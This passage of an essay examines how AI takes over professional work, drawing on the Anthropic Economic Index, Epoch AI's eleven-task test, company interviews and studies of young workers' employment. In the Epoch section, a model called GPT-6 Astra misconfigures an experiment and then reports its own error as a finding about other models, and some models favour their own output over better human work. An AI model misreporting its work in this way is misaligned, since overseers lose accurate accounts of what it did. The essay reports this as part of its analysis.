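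The reply is partly right. None of these cases resembles planning treatment for advanced cancer, and they give no reason to expect software to take over that kind of decision soon. But even routine decisions can be consequential: someone whose eye disease is missed can lose their sight, and a family refused a mortgage can lose the chance to buy a house. If we call a decision routine as soon as software can make it, no evidence could count against the claim. The claim holds up better if it covers only Autor and Manyika's high-stakes, one-off decisions, but it then leaves out a large share of what professionals decide each day.

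The boundary between routine and difficult cases also moves, and in Utah the software helps to set it. The AI referred 28 per cent of requests to a doctor, and the reviewing doctors thought nearly a third of those referrals overcautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more of them. He also expects AI to take on other routine work, such as ordering tests and analysing the results, so that each doctor can manage thousands more patients, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). A doctor with that many patients would depend heavily on the software to identify the cases that were not routine.

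## How workers and companies divide the work with AI

A lender or an eye clinic decides once how far to trust its software and applies that decision to every customer, while people who use a chatbot at work decide again with each request. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published a series of reports on samples of their conversations with Claude, called the Anthropic Economic Index.

An AI classifier puts each conversation into one of five patterns. The first two examples in the table are Anthropic's own.

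| Pattern | Example | How the Index counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | "Translate this document" | Automation |
| Feedback loop | "Edit this email", followed by "make it more casual" | Automation |
| Task iteration | An engineer and Claude work through several drafts of a report | Augmentation |
| Learning | She asks why a deeper beam sags less | Augmentation |
| Validation | She asks Claude to check a calculation she has done | Augmentation |

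The Index classifies validation as augmentation because a person has done the work and asks Claude only to check or improve it. But checking is also a task, and the engineer automates it if she accepts Claude's verdict without redoing the calculation. A profession that handed all its checking to AI would therefore look more augmented in the Index. Conversely, the Index counts feedback loops as automation, even though someone who reads the edited email and asks for a more casual one is judging the result.

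In the first report, validation made up less than 3 per cent of conversations. People asked Claude to write things long before many of them asked it to check things, much as programmers did. Under the sequence claim, AI would take on both writing and checking early.

### How the balance has moved

According to HR Dive, that first report covered more than four million prompts and found 57 per cent augmentation and 43 per cent automation. Users then began delegating more. Appel, McCrory and colleagues found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that by September 2025 the share of directive conversations had risen from 27 to 39 per cent and automation had narrowly overtaken augmentation.

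Companies that connect Claude to their own software through an API (application programming interface) delegated more work to it than people who chat with it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77 per cent of this API traffic involved automation.

In chat, the balance has since shifted slightly back towards augmentation. Anthropic's January 2026 report, which covered conversations from November 2025, put augmentation at 52 per cent and automation at 45. Anthropic (2026) found another slight rise in augmentation in February 2026, with small increases in learning and validation. Automation also fell sharply in API traffic.

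By February, 42 per cent of chat conversations were personal, up from 35 per cent three months earlier, so the chat figures cover recipes and sports scores as well as engineering. Coding was also moving from chat to tools that use the API, where people tend to delegate more. The coding agent Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and the classifier labels each as a separate task, so its growth can change the API percentages even if nobody works differently. The figures therefore don't show that professionals were taking work back from AI.

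Some of the fastest-growing API work came close to making decisions. Programs that watch financial markets and propose specific investments at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months. Anthropic can't see whether a trader reads those proposals before they are acted on.

People who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely to delegate a whole task in chat and more likely to work through it in several rounds. Their conversations also had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher after the researchers adjusted for task type, model and country, though the success ratings came from Claude itself. People may learn to get better results by staying involved, but those who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude before reaching six months.

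### Longer conversations about better-paid work

Anthropic's June 2026 report compares how much Claude decides by itself in different kinds of work, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations and calculations score low because the request largely determines the answer. Apps, games and presentations score high because designing them involves choosing among many possible versions.

The score depends on the product as well as the task. It averages 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the gap arises because people delegate more in Claude Code even when they make the same kind of thing. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds in chat or Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code. Among sessions that use Sonnet, a mid-range Anthropic model, the gap is still 0.26 points, so better models don't explain most of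 it. People seem to delegate more when the product makes it easy.

Anthropic also divided work conversations into thirds by the usual wage for the task. In the best-paid third, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn as in the worst-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. If Claude wrote 1,000 words over 10 turns on a low-paid task, it would write about 2,050 words over about 15 turns on a high-paid one. Anthropic says this looks more like augmentation than replacement, since both Claude and the user did more.

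Users may take more turns in valuable work because they keep the judgment, but they may also have been correcting mistakes. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist, said in January 2026 that Claude struggled most with the most complex tasks, which made human oversight more valuable (Axios, *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026). If users take more turns to correct mistakes, they may need fewer as the models improve. The comparison also leaves out Claude Code, where people delegate most.

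The Index covers one company's users, and an AI assigns the labels. It also doesn't include what users do after the conversation ends. An engineer may spend two hours recalculating everything Claude told her or paste it into a drawing without checking it, and the Index would contain the same conversation in both cases.

Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to records of how the respondents used Claude. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Estimates of the share of tasks AI could already do were about 10 percentage points lower among people with at least 15 years' experience than among people in their first year of work. When asked what AI would never do, respondents most often said it lacked the judgment and knowledge of context their jobs require.

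Heavy delegators were more optimistic than others about their pay and job security, and just as likely to say they were learning more. Anthropic notes that people can feel they are learning while losing skills. Respondents worried more about their junior colleagues than about themselves. Over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 per cent chance of losing their job within a year. The sample doesn't represent the professions, because computing workers and managers together made up more than half of it.

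### Eleven tasks at a research group

Usage records show what people ask AI to do but not whether the results are good enough to use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested this by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, investigating data centres and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

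*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about those models.

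Six newer models took the test in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, though. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

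Synthesis includes both gathering information and deciding what matters in it. The claim that AI takes over synthesis before decisions groups the two together, but Epoch's evidence suggests AI is much better at gathering. A model may find every relevant paper about a bridge site and still mention the soft layer of soil only in the ninth paragraph. An engineer who reads only the summary may then base her decision on the wrong facts.

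A model is a poor judge of its own work because it is biased toward it, and no compiler or proof checker can test whether a research report is good.

Epoch is a small organisation that set its own standards, and 11 tasks can't represent every profession. The test measures automation because no one could help the models. An employee who noticed Astra's output limit could have fixed it in a minute and still saved most of a day. The results are also changing fast. If the two rounds are comparable, Claude's score rose by 17 points in about a month. Epoch had already dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

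### Fewer hires rather than layoffs

Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes few layoffs but reduced hiring. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

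The study discusses three ways in which businesses adapt:

- top-down automation, in which managers choose the work to hand over
- bottom-up experimentation by employees
- reorganising roles around AI

People at the companies said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganisation.

One company deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 per cent. It wouldn't have cut its hiring plans so much if people still had to repeat most of the agent's checks. This kind of validation suits AI best because the rules are already written down.

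Another company decided it no longer needed junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. If the sequence claim is right, AI will take over the synthesis and the executives will keep the decision. But the analysts used to write and defend the queries, and an executive who gets the figures directly from AI may lose the person most likely to notice that a query left out half the customers.

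These accounts come from a supplier's own customers, and managers may be reluctant to tell that supplier about layoffs or a tool that failed. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that Anthropic chose the companies for their range and didn't intend them to represent the economy. He also reports that contractors, especially offshore ones, felt the effects first. A count of employees who lost their jobs would not include these contractors.

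In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they tended to delegate tasks to AI when the work was easy to check or mistakes mattered little (Anthropic, 2025). They mostly kept design decisions that needed taste or knowledge of the organisation. Developers at Microsoft said they wanted a similar division of work.

A year later, the amount of delegated work had become hard to supervise. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 employees' agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Instead, employees built tools to monitor the agents' work. They still decided what the agents should do, but they had to choose which results to look at, much as only some mammograms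 in the Swedish screening programme went to a second radiologist.

Anthropic's internal employment study found that its hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical knowledge. Juniors fell from 27 per cent of technical hires in early 2025 to 9 per cent in 2026, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article about the study on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

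Juniors fell from 21 to 14 per cent of the company's technical staff, but their number may have grown because the whole company roughly tripled in size. If technical staff tripled too, the number of juniors doubled, from 21 to 42 for every 100 technical staff at the start. At a company that isn't growing, the same change in hiring would leave far fewer places for beginners.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

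In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used data from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to the least exposed occupations, after allowing for changes at each firm. A revised version in November 2025 put the fall at 16 per cent.

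A relative fall can happen while employers are still hiring. If the number of young people in the least exposed jobs grew from 100 to 110, a 16 per cent relative fall would leave about 92 in the most exposed jobs, assuming they also started at 100. If the number in the least exposed jobs shrank to 95, the same relative fall would leave about 80. Older workers in the exposed occupations did not see the same decline.

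Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work, and held up where they mostly use it to augment work. This suggests that the distinction matters for jobs as well as for describing conversations. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues took their measure of automation and augmentation from the Economic Index, so an occupation in which people often ask Claude to check things counts as augmented, even if that checking used to be a junior's job.

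The decline could also have other causes. It began in late 2022, well before agents could take on whole programming tasks, when interest rates were rising and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they left out technology firms, which weakens that explanation. Still, a company under pressure can cut its graduate intake more easily than its experienced staff, with or without AI.

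Anthropic's economists Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI since ChatGPT's release, according to TechInformed. They found tentative evidence, however, that hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into those occupations had slowed. According to Anthropic, their measure of exposure combines a list of the tasks in about 800 occupations, ratings of whether a language model could at least double the speed of each task, and records of what people actually use Claude for.

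A Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), found even smaller effects. It linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's launch. The data end before agents spread in 2025, so they don't show how agents have affected pay and hours since.

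Hiring can slow while unemployment stays steady. Suppose a firm of 100 people normally loses 10 a year and hires 12. If it hires only six, it ends the year with 96 staff without dismissing anyone. The six people it would otherwise have hired may take another kind of job or stay at university, so they may not be counted as unemployed in the occupation they hoped to enter. The companies Anthropic interviewed described much the same thing.

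For programmers and analysts, this pattern broadly fits the claim that AI takes over synthesis and checking first while people keep the consequential decisions. Employers seem to want fewer people for routine code, database queries and document checks, which are mostly synthesis, design iteration and validation, while demand for experienced staff has held up better. But job titles show only roughly who makes which decisions. A company may keep its senior staff because they make better decisions than AI, or because it hasn't yet built a system to replace them.

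The evidence is much thinner for licensed professions. The number of American radiologists has grown, and regulation reserves much of the work of doctors, lawyers and engineers for people with licences. Trainees don't have the same protection. In most American states, engineers need about four years of experience, usually under a licensed engineer, before they can seal drawings, so a firm that stops hiring graduates now will have fewer newly licensed engineers in four years.
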